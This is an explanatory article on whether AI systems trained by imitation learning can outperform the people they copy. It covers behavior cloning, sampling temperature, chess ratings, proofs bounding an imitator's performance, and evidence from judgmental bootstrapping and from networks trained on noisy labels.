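# Whether Imitation Learning Can Exceed the Skill of Its Human Demonstrators

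## Imitation learning and what counts as beating the demonstrator

Imitation learning trains AI systems on examples of skilled behavior. Developers record what a person does in many situations and train a system to do what that person would do in similar ones. The person recorded is the demonstrator (sometimes another program plays this part), and the trained system is the imitator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace the method to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, an early self-driving system that turned visual input directly into control commands. Developers have since applied it to robots, video games, medical treatment decisions and text generation.

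An imitator learns only from a record of what the demonstrator did, without a score. In reinforcement learning, the best-known form of outcome-based training, a system receives a reward that depends on the result of its actions, such as a point for winning a chess game. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the aim of imitation learning as coming close to the demonstrator's performance on a reward that the learner never observes. The appeal is largely practical, since it is easier to show a robot how to grasp a cup than to write a formula that rewards good grasping.

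Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether a system that only copies people is limited to their level of skill, given that AI had caught up with people on many tests largely by learning to predict what people would do. The answer also matters for safety because some researchers hope to make AI safe by training it to act as humans would, with no reward for results. They need to know how capable such a system can be and how far it could move beyond the people it copies.

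### Learning to predict the recorded action

Behavior cloning, the simplest version of imitation learning, treats copying as a prediction problem. The training data consists of situations paired with the action the demonstrator took in each, such as a driver's view of the road and turn of the wheel, or a chess position and the move played. Given a situation, the model assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts it until the recorded actions get high probabilities.

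The usual measure of success is the cross-entropy loss. For one pair it is

loss = −log p(recorded action | situation)

If a model gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, its loss on that pair is about 0.11, using natural logarithms. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs.

Suppose the data contain the same chess position ten times, and six of the players chose move A, three chose B and one chose C. A model that gives the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90. Equal probabilities for all three moves give 1.10. A model that puts 0.9 on A and 0.05 on each of the others does worse, at 1.26, because it was too confident about A the four times someone played another move. The loss is smallest, at 0.90, when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. An exact imitator is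 a model that has reached this minimum and reproduces the demonstrators' probabilities perfectly. The loss is the same whether move A is a winning move or a blunder, because the formula doesn't include the result of the game.

When the data come from several people, the exact imitator learns their mixture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write this out for k demonstrators who contribute equally. If demonstrator i picks action y in situation x with probability f_i(y|x), the exact imitator picks it with probability

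(1/k) × [f_1(y|x) + f_2(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

An exact imitator can behave unlike any of the people it imitates. In the example above, each of the ten players might stick to one move whenever the position came up, and the imitator would still switch between A, B and C.

To use the model, a developer gives it the current situation, draws an action from the probabilities it outputs, and repeats this with each new situation until the task is over. Copying often goes wrong at this stage because a small error can lead to a situation that no demonstrator met, where the model predicts poorly and makes further errors. In an older analysis, the imitator's shortfall could grow with the square of the task's length when every step carries a reward. For demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues reduced this to growth in proportion to length, and to no growth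 when the total reward stays within a fixed range. Both results assume that the model is of a kind that could represent the demonstrator's behavior. As predicted, the shortfall did not increase with task length when they trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari game player.

### Next-word prediction as imitation

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, starts out as a behavior clone of the people who wrote its training text. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model is given the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability to every word that might follow, including 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next in the text. If the text so far is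 the situation and the next word is the action, this is the same formula that *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) gives as the loss for behavior cloning.

The way the model produces text also matches. It draws a word, adds it to the text, and computes probabilities for the next word. Chess games can be treated the same way because players record them as strings of moves. Zhang and colleagues trained their chess models on such strings, using the same kind of network that developers use for language.

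A finished chatbot learns only partly by imitation. Jurafsky and Martin divide the training into three stages. Pretraining on huge amounts of text produces a base model, which only predicts text. Instruction tuning continues with the same loss on a smaller collection of instructions and good responses. This is still imitation, as Cunningham points out, though it gives more weight to a narrower group of demonstrators, the people whom the developers paid to write the responses. In the last stage, people judge which of two responses is better, and the model is trained on those judgments by reinforcement learning or a similar method. Because this stage uses some form of reward, the clean test of what imitation alone can do is a base model, or a chess model that learned only from game records.

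### Temperature

A developer can also change how an imitator acts after training has ended, without touching what it learned. The usual control is the temperature, written τ. Each probability is raised to the power 1/τ, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to 1:

new p_i = p_i^(1/τ) / [p_1^(1/τ) + p_2^(1/τ) + …]

For the three moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0.1 the power is 10, and move A ends up with more than 99.9%. As the temperature goes to 0, the limit is greedy play, which always takes the most likely move. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

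Jurafsky and Martin define temperature a little differently, by dividing the network's raw scores by τ before the network converts them into probabilities. The two definitions are equivalent because a probability is proportional to e raised to the raw score. Dividing the score by τ is therefore the same as raising the probability to the power 1/τ, up to a constant that the rescaling removes.

At a temperature of 1, an imitator makes each choice about as often as its demonstrators did. Below 1, it makes their most common choice more often than they did, even though it was trained only to imitate them. This helps only if that choice is a good one, because lowering the temperature favors the most common choice whether or not it is good. Jurafsky and Martin note that in open-ended writing, always picking the most likely word produces generic and repetitive text, while a temperature of 1 lets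 through enough rare words to make some sentences weird. Developers usually choose a setting between the two.

### Chess ratings

Much of the best evidence on imitators comes from chess, where a rating puts a number on playing strength. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, predicts a player's expected score from the difference in rating. The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. If d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

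expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) give the example of a player rated 1950 facing one rated 1750. The rating difference d is 200, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1/1.316, or about 0.76 points per game. Over a hundred games, that player should score about 76 points, for example with 76 wins and 24 losses or 52 wins and 48 draws. After each game, the system raises or lowers a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

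Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated 2000 or higher and found it largely accurate. The formula leaves out the advantage of moving first, which Berg put at about 35 rating points, and players who faced much stronger opponents did somewhat better than it predicts. A small rating gap between an imitator and its demonstrators is therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill unless each side plays White in half the games.

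Online servers have mostly moved to later rating systems. Lichess, the free server from which Zhang and colleagues took their games, uses Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is and predicts results closer to even when the uncertainty is large. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, new players start at 1500 and the median player stays close to that number. A rating has meaning only within the pool of players that produced it, so a 1500 on Lichess and a 1500 from the International Chess Federation represent different strengths. Comparing a model with its demonstrators therefore requires ratings from the same pool.

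### Four yardsticks

"Better than its demonstrators" can mean several things once there is more than one demonstrator. Cunningham separates four of them for questions with numerical answers. He measures error by taking the difference between an answer and the truth, squaring it, and averaging over the questions. An AI could then have a smaller error than any of the following:

- the average demonstrator, meaning the average of the errors that the individual people make (Cunningham's "weak" sense of superhuman);
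- the averaged answer, meaning the error that remains after averaging everyone's answers to each question ("medium");
- the best demonstrator, meaning the one person with the smallest error over the whole set of questions ("strong");
- the best answer to each question, where the comparison on every question is with whichever person came closest on it ("super-strong").

The invented answers below pull the four apart. Three people and four imitators answer two questions, whose true answers are 30 and 60.

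| | Question 1 (truth 30) | Question 2 (truth 60) | Mean squared error | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 31 | 70 | 50.5 | |
| Ben | 40 | 61 | 50.5 | |
| Cleo | 25 | 55 | 25 | |
| Averaged answer | 32 | 62 | 4 | |
| Best answer to each question | 31 | 61 | 1 | |
| Imitator P | 36 | 54 | 36 | average demonstrator |
| Imitator Q | 34 | 56 | 16 | average and best demonstrator |
| Imitator R | 31 | 62 | 2.5 | all but the best answer to each question |
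| Imitator S | 30 | 61 | 0.5 | all four |

The three people's errors average 42, so Imitator P, with 36, counts as superhuman in the weak sense even though it does worse than Cleo. Cleo is never very close, but she is the best demonstrator because she avoids the large misses that Ana and Ben each make once. The averaged answer beats her comfortably because her low guesses offset their high ones.

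The averaged answer is never further off than the demonstrators are on average, but Cunningham notes that it can be better or worse than the best demonstrator. If Ana and Ben had both answered 45 to the question about 30, and Cleo had answered 30, the average would be 40 and Cleo would be exactly right. Averaging works when people err in different directions rather than mostly in the same one.

Beating the best answer to each question is normally by far the hardest of the four yardsticks. In Cunningham's analysis, removing noise and combining expertise are enough for the other three, but this one also requires connecting pieces of knowledge that no one person holds together, having better prior assumptions about the world than people do, or using knowledge that people apply but cannot state. Numerical questions can be an exception. If two people answer 25 and 35 and the truth is 30, the average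 is exactly right and neither person is. Answers can't be averaged this way when the options are fixed, such as the legal moves in a chess position. A majority vote can only return a move that some demonstrator chose, so it can match the best of those moves but never beat it.

Research on imitation learning often avoids these distinctions by assuming a single demonstrator. Foster and colleagues, for example, measure an imitator by the demonstrator's expected reward minus the imitator's. When one person gives one answer to each question, all four yardsticks give the same number. Zhang and colleagues, who do have many demonstrators, use "transcendence" only for a model whose average reward exceeds that of the best single one. A chess rating above that of every player in the training data meets the same standard. It doesn't show that the model matches the best answer any demonstrator would give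 to each question, because a rating sums up whole games. A model with a higher rating than all its demonstrators may still miss moves that a weaker player among them would have found.

Judging whether an imitator has beaten its demonstrators also requires a standard of correctness that does not come from them. Cunningham points out that many tests of AI use human answers as the key, so a system loses marks when it is right and the human graders are wrong. Chess avoids this problem because its rules decide who won.

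## The argument that imitation has a ceiling, and what it proves

### Who makes the claim

The best-known statement of the ceiling comes from research on the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. A year later its developers presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained that they dropped the human games because expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". They gave no argument for this and only cited a 1984 book on expert systems, programs that follow rules engineers collected from specialists.

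"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" compares AlphaGo Zero with a second network of the same design, trained on human games from an online Go server. The second network predicted the human move in 60.4% of the positions in a test set, more than earlier programs had managed. It was also better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. So in Go, learning from results produced a stronger player than learning from human moves, and skill at predicting experts was a poor guide to playing strength. But a match between two programs doesn't show whether the human-trained player was stronger or weaker than the people it learned from. That player also wasn't a pure imitator, since its network learned to predict the winner as well and it searched ahead before moving.

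Human games can still be a useful starting point. AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, first learned from human games, then continued with reinforcement learning, and won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. AlphaGo Zero later beat it by 89 games to 11. If there is a ceiling, it applies to systems that learn only from human data.

Silver has since made a broader version of the claim with Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) says that imitating humans in isolation "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and ...". One reason is that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system. Another is that new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people already understand, so existing data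 can't contain them. Silver and Sutton also expect an imitator to inherit its demonstrators' errors. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and people got past such ideas by running experiments, which an imitator doesn't do. These reasons concern gaps and errors in the human record as a whole, so they leave open whether an imitator could surpass any single person by combining what different people knew.

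In the same essay, Silver and Sutton use the stronger phrase "impenetrable ceiling" for systems that human judges reward. Such a system can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. This limit applies to a kind of outcome-based training and has no bearing on copying.

Some researchers who work on AI safety also expect a ceiling. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a proposal for getting useful work out of systems that predict human text, rejects pure imitation partly because there is "no reason to believe" that it would generalize beyond the ability of the people imitated. In their survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call the question a common point of confusion. They answer that the imitator is not generally intended to outperform its demonstrator, and that the exceptions add other mechanisms to plain copying. Both works state what to expect from imitation without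 proving that it can't do better.

### The proof for a single choice

Zhang and colleagues do give a proof, for a narrower claim. To their mixture of k demonstrators they add a reward r(x, y) for taking action y in situation x. If a player picks action y with probability f(y|x), the player's average reward in that situation is

r_x(f) = f(y_1|x) r(x, y_1) + f(y_2|x) r(x, y_2) + …

The reward is the sum of the probabilities, each multiplied by its own fixed number, so it is linear in the probabilities. If one player's probabilities are the average of two other players', that player's reward is the average of theirs.

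An exact imitator of pooled data is such a player, because what it learns is the mixture. Its reward in every situation is therefore the average of the demonstrators' rewards there. Averaging over situations preserves this, so with R for the average reward over all situations,

R(exact imitator) = (1/k) × [R(f_1) + R(f_2) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ the largest R(f_i)

The last step holds because an average is never larger than the largest number in it. This is Proposition 1 of their paper.

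Suppose two chess players, Dana and Eli, reach the same position equally often. The position has three reasonable moves, worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 points on average to whoever plays them.

| | Move A (0.8) | Move B (0.5) | Move C (0.1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Eli | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Exact imitator | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The imitator's 0.59 is halfway between Dana's 0.67 and Eli's 0.51. In a second position, just as common, Eli is the better player and averages 0.60 to Dana's 0.40, so the imitator gets 0.50. Over both positions, Dana averages 0.535, Eli 0.555 and the imitator 0.545. Someone who could play like Dana in the first position and like Eli in the second would average 0.635. The imitator has learned from both players, but it only matches the average of their scores.

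Besides setting a ceiling, the proof shows that an exact imitator ties with a single demonstrator and, when there are several of unequal skill, always does worse than the best one. It matches only the weakest of Cunningham's four yardsticks, the average demonstrator. In the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, an exact imitator would give one of their three answers at random, so its average error would be 42, the same as theirs. It couldn't produce the average of their answers, which was much more accurate, because none of them gave that answer.

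Zhang and colleagues assume the imitator has unlimited data and can learn any function, so a larger model or more data would not change their conclusion.

### From single choices to whole games

Proposition 1 takes the situations as given. In a game or a long task, however, each action affects which situations come next, so a player's result depends on the whole run, from start to finish. The same proof works with runs in place of actions. If an imitator produces every possible run with the same probability as the pooled demonstrators do, against the same opponents, its average result again equals the average of the demonstrators' results.

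To produce the same runs in the same proportions as its demonstrators, an imitator has to take into account what has happened so far in the run. Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both go right. One demonstrator gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse, so each succeeds in 9% of attempts. An imitator trained equally on both that sees how the first step went can work out whom it is probably copying. After a good first step, that is usually the demonstrator who is bad at the second, so the imitator also succeeds in 9% of attempts. An imitator that looks at each step separately gets each one right half the time and succeeds in 25% of attempts. It copies the demonstrators' combined behavior at each step exactly, but it beats both of them because it can switch from copying one to copying the other mid-task, which gives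 it a different mix of runs from either.

A trained model never matches its demonstrators perfectly anyway, so the useful question is how much a mismatch can change the result. Let P be the imitator's distribution over whole runs and Q the demonstrators', and score each run from 0 to 1, as chess does with a loss, a draw and a win. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event, such as "White wins" or "the game opens with the king's pawn". The difference between the average results is a sum over all runs:

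average under P − average under Q = sum of [P(run) − Q(run)] × result(run)

Only runs that P makes more likely than Q can add to this sum, and none of them has a result above 1. The sum therefore can't exceed the total extra probability that P gives to those runs. That total is the total variation distance. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit with the sign reversed, so

|average under P − average under Q| ≤ total variation distance between P and Q

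Because of the absolute value, the bound limits both how much better and how much worse than its demonstrators an imitator can play while producing nearly the same games. If the distance is 0.03 and the demonstrators average 0.50 against some opponent, the imitator averages between 0.47 and 0.53. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of at most about 21 rating points. Conversely, an imitator 200 points stronger than its demonstrators, which scores 0.76 where they score 0.50, must differ from them by a distance of at least 0.26.

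A large distance between an imitator and its demonstrators doesn't imply a large difference in results. An imitator that always opened with a pawn its demonstrators never opened with would be at a distance of 1, the maximum, and might score exactly as they do. The distance limits how much their results can differ, but it takes other evidence to tell whether the imitator plays better or worse.

Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance at each move of playing something its demonstrators never would. Over forty moves, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. The bound then allows the average result to rise from 0.50 to as much as 0.83, a gain of roughly 275 rating points, or to fall by the same amount. A model that closely matches people move by move can therefore be a noticeably different player over a game.

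Foster and colleagues analyzed the same gap without assuming that the demonstrator plays well. They considered a limit based on total variation distance trivial and proved a sharper one using a related measure, the squared Hellinger distance. Their theorems cover only how far the imitator can fall short of the demonstrator. But when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, their reasoning starts from the fact that results can differ only in runs where the imitator and demonstrator would at some point act differently. That fact also limits how far the imitator can exceed the demonstrator. With such a demonstrator, doubling the number of recorded runs halves the limit. If the demonstrator's choices vary, halving it takes about four times as many runs.

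As long as the model can represent the demonstrator, more recordings of the same demonstrator bring the imitator closer to the demonstrator's level, whether it was worse or better before. Developers therefore can't expect to make an imitator better than its demonstrators just by collecting more of the same data.

Safety researchers use a similar limit for another purpose. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), for example, shows that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control, its probability is also limited with the imitator in control.

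### What the argument assumes

Each step of the argument depends on a condition that real systems may not meet, and most of the ways an imitator might outperform its demonstrators work by violating one of these conditions.

The argument requires the imitator to learn the demonstrators' exact probabilities in every situation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that chess doesn't allow this beyond the opening. After about move 15, it is very unlikely that every player in their data has met a given position, and most positions occur only once, with one recorded move. In those positions, the model has no move frequencies to copy and must work from similar positions. If it smooths over individual slips or brings in useful knowledge from elsewhere, it can end up with better probabilities than the players in the data.

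**Unchanged sampling.** The imitator must sample from the probabilities it learned. Lowering the temperature breaks this condition. With the same training, greedy play always picks move A in the first position above and earns 0.8, more than Dana's 0.67. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as necessary for beating the best demonstrator, but this claim applies to their setting, where the other conditions hold. They tested the prediction on chess models.

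The proof compares the imitator and the demonstrators in situations that the training data cover. This condition fails when a model is asked to continue from a situation that none of its demonstrators met. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends doing this instead of imitation, on the grounds that a predictor could produce the work of a person who has never existed, if that person would plausibly exist in the situation described. Under that proposal, the limit becomes what any conceivable human could do. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give a more ordinary example, in which an imitator learns from a slow algorithm and then handles problems far larger than the algorithm could practically solve.

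**The same time and resources.** The proof compares one run by the imitator with one run by a demonstrator, without accounting for the time or resources each run uses. Running an imitator faster, in many copies, or with more steps of work per answer does not meet this condition. AlphaGo Zero gives some idea of how much extra computation can matter, though its network had not learned from people. Its rating was 3,055 when the network simply played its top-ranked move and 5,185 when it also searched ahead for five seconds per move.

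The mixture in Proposition 1 gives every demonstrator the same share of the data in every situation. Zhang and colleagues remark that without this assumption an imitator might beat the best demonstrator "with a bayesian weighting", but they leave the analysis to future work. They probably mean weighting each demonstrator by the probability that he or she is the one acting in a given situation.

Suppose, in the example of Dana and Eli, that Dana supplies 90% of the recorded moves in the position she plays better, and Eli supplies 90% in his. The exact imitator then averages 0.654 in the first position and 0.58 in the second, or 0.617 overall. Eli, the better of the two, averages 0.555, so the imitator beats both of them at a temperature of 1.

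This can happen only if the weights change with the situation. If Dana supplied 70% of the moves in both positions, the imitator's result would be a weighted average of the two players' overall results, so it couldn't exceed Eli's. Written text may come closer to the favorable case than chess games do, since people tend to write more about subjects they know.

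## Averaging out demonstrators' mistakes

People make many mistakes that they would not repeat. A doctor who grades the same scan twice may give it two different grades, and a chess player may miss a threat one day that he would see the next. A learner that kept what people do regularly and dropped these slips would outperform the people it imitates, even though nothing in its training data marks the slips as wrong. Researchers call this denoising.

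An exact imitator can't average out its demonstrators' mistakes, since it can only repeat one of their answers, as with Ana, Ben and Cleo. Other ways of training do give the average. If the model must answer with a single number, and its loss is the squared difference from the recorded answers, the loss is smallest at their mean. When the options are fixed, a developer can get a similar effect by taking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. This amounts to a vote among the demonstrators, and lowering an imitator's temperature moves it toward the winning option.

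Some averaging also happens unintentionally, because a model's predictions for rare situations depend partly on similar ones. If one player blunders in a position and players in similar positions don't, the blunder has little effect on the model's prediction. Simple models average the most, since they have little room to store exceptions.

### The error of an average

How much averaging helps depends on how similar people's errors are. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, and split each person's error into three parts:

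error of person i = b + c + e_i

Here b is a bias that everyone has on every question, such as a habit of guessing low. The part c is also common to everyone, but it varies by question and averages zero. The part e_i is personal and independent of everyone else's. Let s² be the variance of c + e_i, which is a person's average squared error without the bias, and let r be the correlation between two people's errors. Then c has a variance of rs² and each e_i has a variance of (1 − r)s².

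Averaging leaves b and c untouched because everyone has them. The personal parts partly cancel. The sum of n independent errors has a variance of n(1 − r)s², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves (1 − r)s²/n. Adding the shared part gives

variance of the average's error = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The mean squared error is this variance plus b².

The table below takes the square root to get the typical error, as a share of one person's typical error, with no common bias.

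| People averaged | Errors unrelated (r = 0) | Errors partly shared (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.50 |

If demonstrators' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, averaging the actions of an unlimited number of people only halves the typical error, and averaging those of ten people provides most of that reduction.

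The formula also applies to repeated judgments by one person. The shared part then includes all of that person's habits, good and bad, so only inconsistent errors cancel. A model of one demonstrator can therefore remove careless mistakes, and a model of many demonstrators can also remove their individual quirks.

### Majority votes

When people choose between fixed options, a majority vote serves as the average. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two options, independently of the others. With three voters, there is a 21.6% chance that all are right and a 43.2% chance that exactly two are, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. This rises to about 75% with 11 voters and about 98% with 101.

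By the same arithmetic, voting makes the result worse when voters are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 2%. When there are many options, the right one can win without a majority, as long as it is more common than any single wrong one.

The benefit of a majority vote depends heavily on people making independent mistakes. Suppose a common misconception affects a quarter of the questions. Each person is right 30% of the time on those questions and 70% of the time on the rest, which is still 60% overall. A majority of 101 people gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 75% of the time, compared with 98% if their mistakes were independent.

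### Models of judges

The oldest evidence that a copy can be more accurate than the person copied comes from psychology. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) observed that a clinician "has his days" and, when tired, bored or distracted, may judge the same case differently from the last time. Goldberg asked whether the clinician's strategy could be separated from this unreliability without any information about the right answers.

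He reanalyzed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only the scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula:

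predicted rating = constant + w_1 × score_1 + w_2 × score_2 + … + w_11 × score_11

He chose the weights that came closest to that psychologist's own ratings and didn't use the diagnoses, so each formula imitated one demonstrator. Forecasters call this method judgmental bootstrapping. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) explains that it uses only an expert's predictions and the information the expert had.

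Goldberg then calculated the correlation of each psychologist's ratings, and each formula's, with the actual diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Psychologists | Linear models of them |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Of the 29 psychologists, 25 were less accurate than the models that copied them. The most accurate model, a copy of the third-best psychologist, was more accurate than all 29. To check that the result held on new patients, Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest. The models were still more accurate in 79% of the comparisons. When he used only a tenth of the profiles, or about 86, they were more accurate in 72%.

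An equation known as the lens model equation shows where the gain comes from. It uses four quantities. R_e measures how well the best possible linear formula predicts the truth, and R_s how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas, so it measures how well the judge weighs the scores. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and it is positive when the judge knows something useful that no linear formula captures. Then

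accuracy of the judge = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

accuracy of the model = G × R_e

The model applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so R_s drops out, but it loses C's contribution. In Goldberg's data, the average values were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08, so the model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Compared with the judge, the model gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses about 0.05 from the missing knowledge, a net gain of about 0.03.

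Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.35, a larger gain than modeling a single psychologist produced. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings then lowered accuracy slightly, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency and the formula left out the psychologists' nonlinear knowledge.

Later reviews mostly agree with Goldberg about the direction of the effect. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments (the version published in 2008 has 249 tasks). On average, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and models of the same people had a correlation of 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth concluded that removing inconsistency usually helps more than losing a judge's special knowledge hurts.

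This larger gain calls for caution. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy as G × R_e and didn't test the models on new cases, which they say is the only real test. About four fifths of the tasks were laboratory studies, and most of those gave people only two or three cues. The models' advantage was also smaller when the judges had more expertise or had to find the cues for themselves. Experts had more useful knowledge that the models missed, with an average C of 0.17 compared with 0.03 for novices.

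Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies in which people received feedback. In 39 comparisons from medicine, business, education and psychology, the model was more accurate than the people it modeled in 28, less accurate in 10 and equal in one. The median gain in correlation was 0.04. The models did worst in a study where clinicians and students estimated IQ from Rorschach inkblot tests, and both groups beat their models by 0.14 or more. In another study of the same task, the models were ahead by 0.05. These gains are closer to Goldberg's than to the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's review. They also fit the conclusion of Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, that modeling a judge improves judgments "slightly" under almost any realistic conditions.

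It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the judge. Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that linear models with random weights also beat real judges. The weights presumably need sensible signs, since a formula with random signs would point the wrong way half the time. If Dawes is right, much of the benefit comes from adding up the scores consistently, and the judge's own weights matter less. The linear form is then a kind of prior knowledge that happens to suit these tasks, which gives an imitator a separate way to outperform its demonstrator.

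Cunningham cites a review by Camerer and Johnson (1991), *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, which found that linear models beat experts at clinical judgments with a small number of cues. Computers took decades longer to match people at many other judgments. Cunningham thinks the main difference is that the early results apply where there are fewer cues than examples, and that computers have only recently learned to handle problems with far more cues, such as images. Evidence from neural networks is therefore more relevant to today's imitators than evidence from linear models.

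### Networks trained on wrong labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, tested whether a teacher's accuracy limits a neural network. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and changed a chosen share of the training labels, each to a wrong digit picked at random. An image kept the same label throughout training, so the network couldn't cancel out errors by seeing several labels for the same image. They trained a small network on 50,000 of these images and tested it on correctly labeled images.

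| Wrong labels in training | Network's errors on the test |
|---|---|
| none | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

A network trained by a teacher that was wrong 80% of the time was right about 92% of the time. Guan and colleagues found that the network's error rate rises catastrophically only when the teacher is extremely unreliable.

When 80% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other digits, each wrong digit gets about 8.9% of the labels and the right one gets 20%. Among many images that look like a seven, "seven" is therefore still the most common label by a wide margin. The network learns this by treating similar images alike. If it imitated the teacher exactly, by drawing its answers at random from the learned probabilities, it would still be wrong 80% of the time. It does better because it always chooses the digit with the highest learned probability.

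Cleaning up noise this way takes a lot of data. Guan and colleagues estimated how much by calculating the mutual information between a label and the true digit, meaning how much the label reduces one's uncertainty about the digit. With ten equally common digits, a correct label carries ln 10, or 2.3 units. A label that is right 20% of the time carries

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.089/0.1) ≈ 0.044

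So 60,000 such labels should be worth about 60,000 × 0.044/2.3 = 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

Real human errors are harder to average out. Guan and colleagues also worked with photographs of the retina, which doctors grade on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph twice gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. The training set had 126,522 photographs, most of them graded by only a few of the 54 doctors. For the test set, three retina specialists discussed each disputed photograph until they agreed on a grade.

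A network trained on the doctors' average opinion was wrong on 23.83% of the test photographs. Guan and colleagues then gave the network a separate output for each of 30 doctors, and one more for all the others combined, so that it learned to predict what each doctor would say. Averaging these predictions reduced the error to 21.86%, and giving some of the modeled doctors more weight than others reduced it to 20.58%. They learned the weights from how well the modeled doctors predicted other doctors' grades, so this step used no correct answers either.

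This experiment shows that a better way of averaging people's opinions produces a more accurate network. It doesn't show that the network beat the doctors, because it compares networks with each other, without the individual doctors' error rates on the same photographs. The digit experiment does show a learner that far outperformed its teacher, but the teacher's errors were artificial and fully random.

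### Copies of pilots and machine operators

In the early 1990s, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, and his colleagues noticed a similar effect in control tasks. To copy people's skills, they recorded them balancing a simulated pole on a moving cart or flying a simulated plane, and used a program to turn the recordings into decision rules. The rules sometimes controlled the machine more smoothly than the person had, which Michie called the "clean-up effect". A person's record includes moments of inattention and the corrections that follow them, and a program that looks for a compact set of rules tends to discard actions that fit no pattern.

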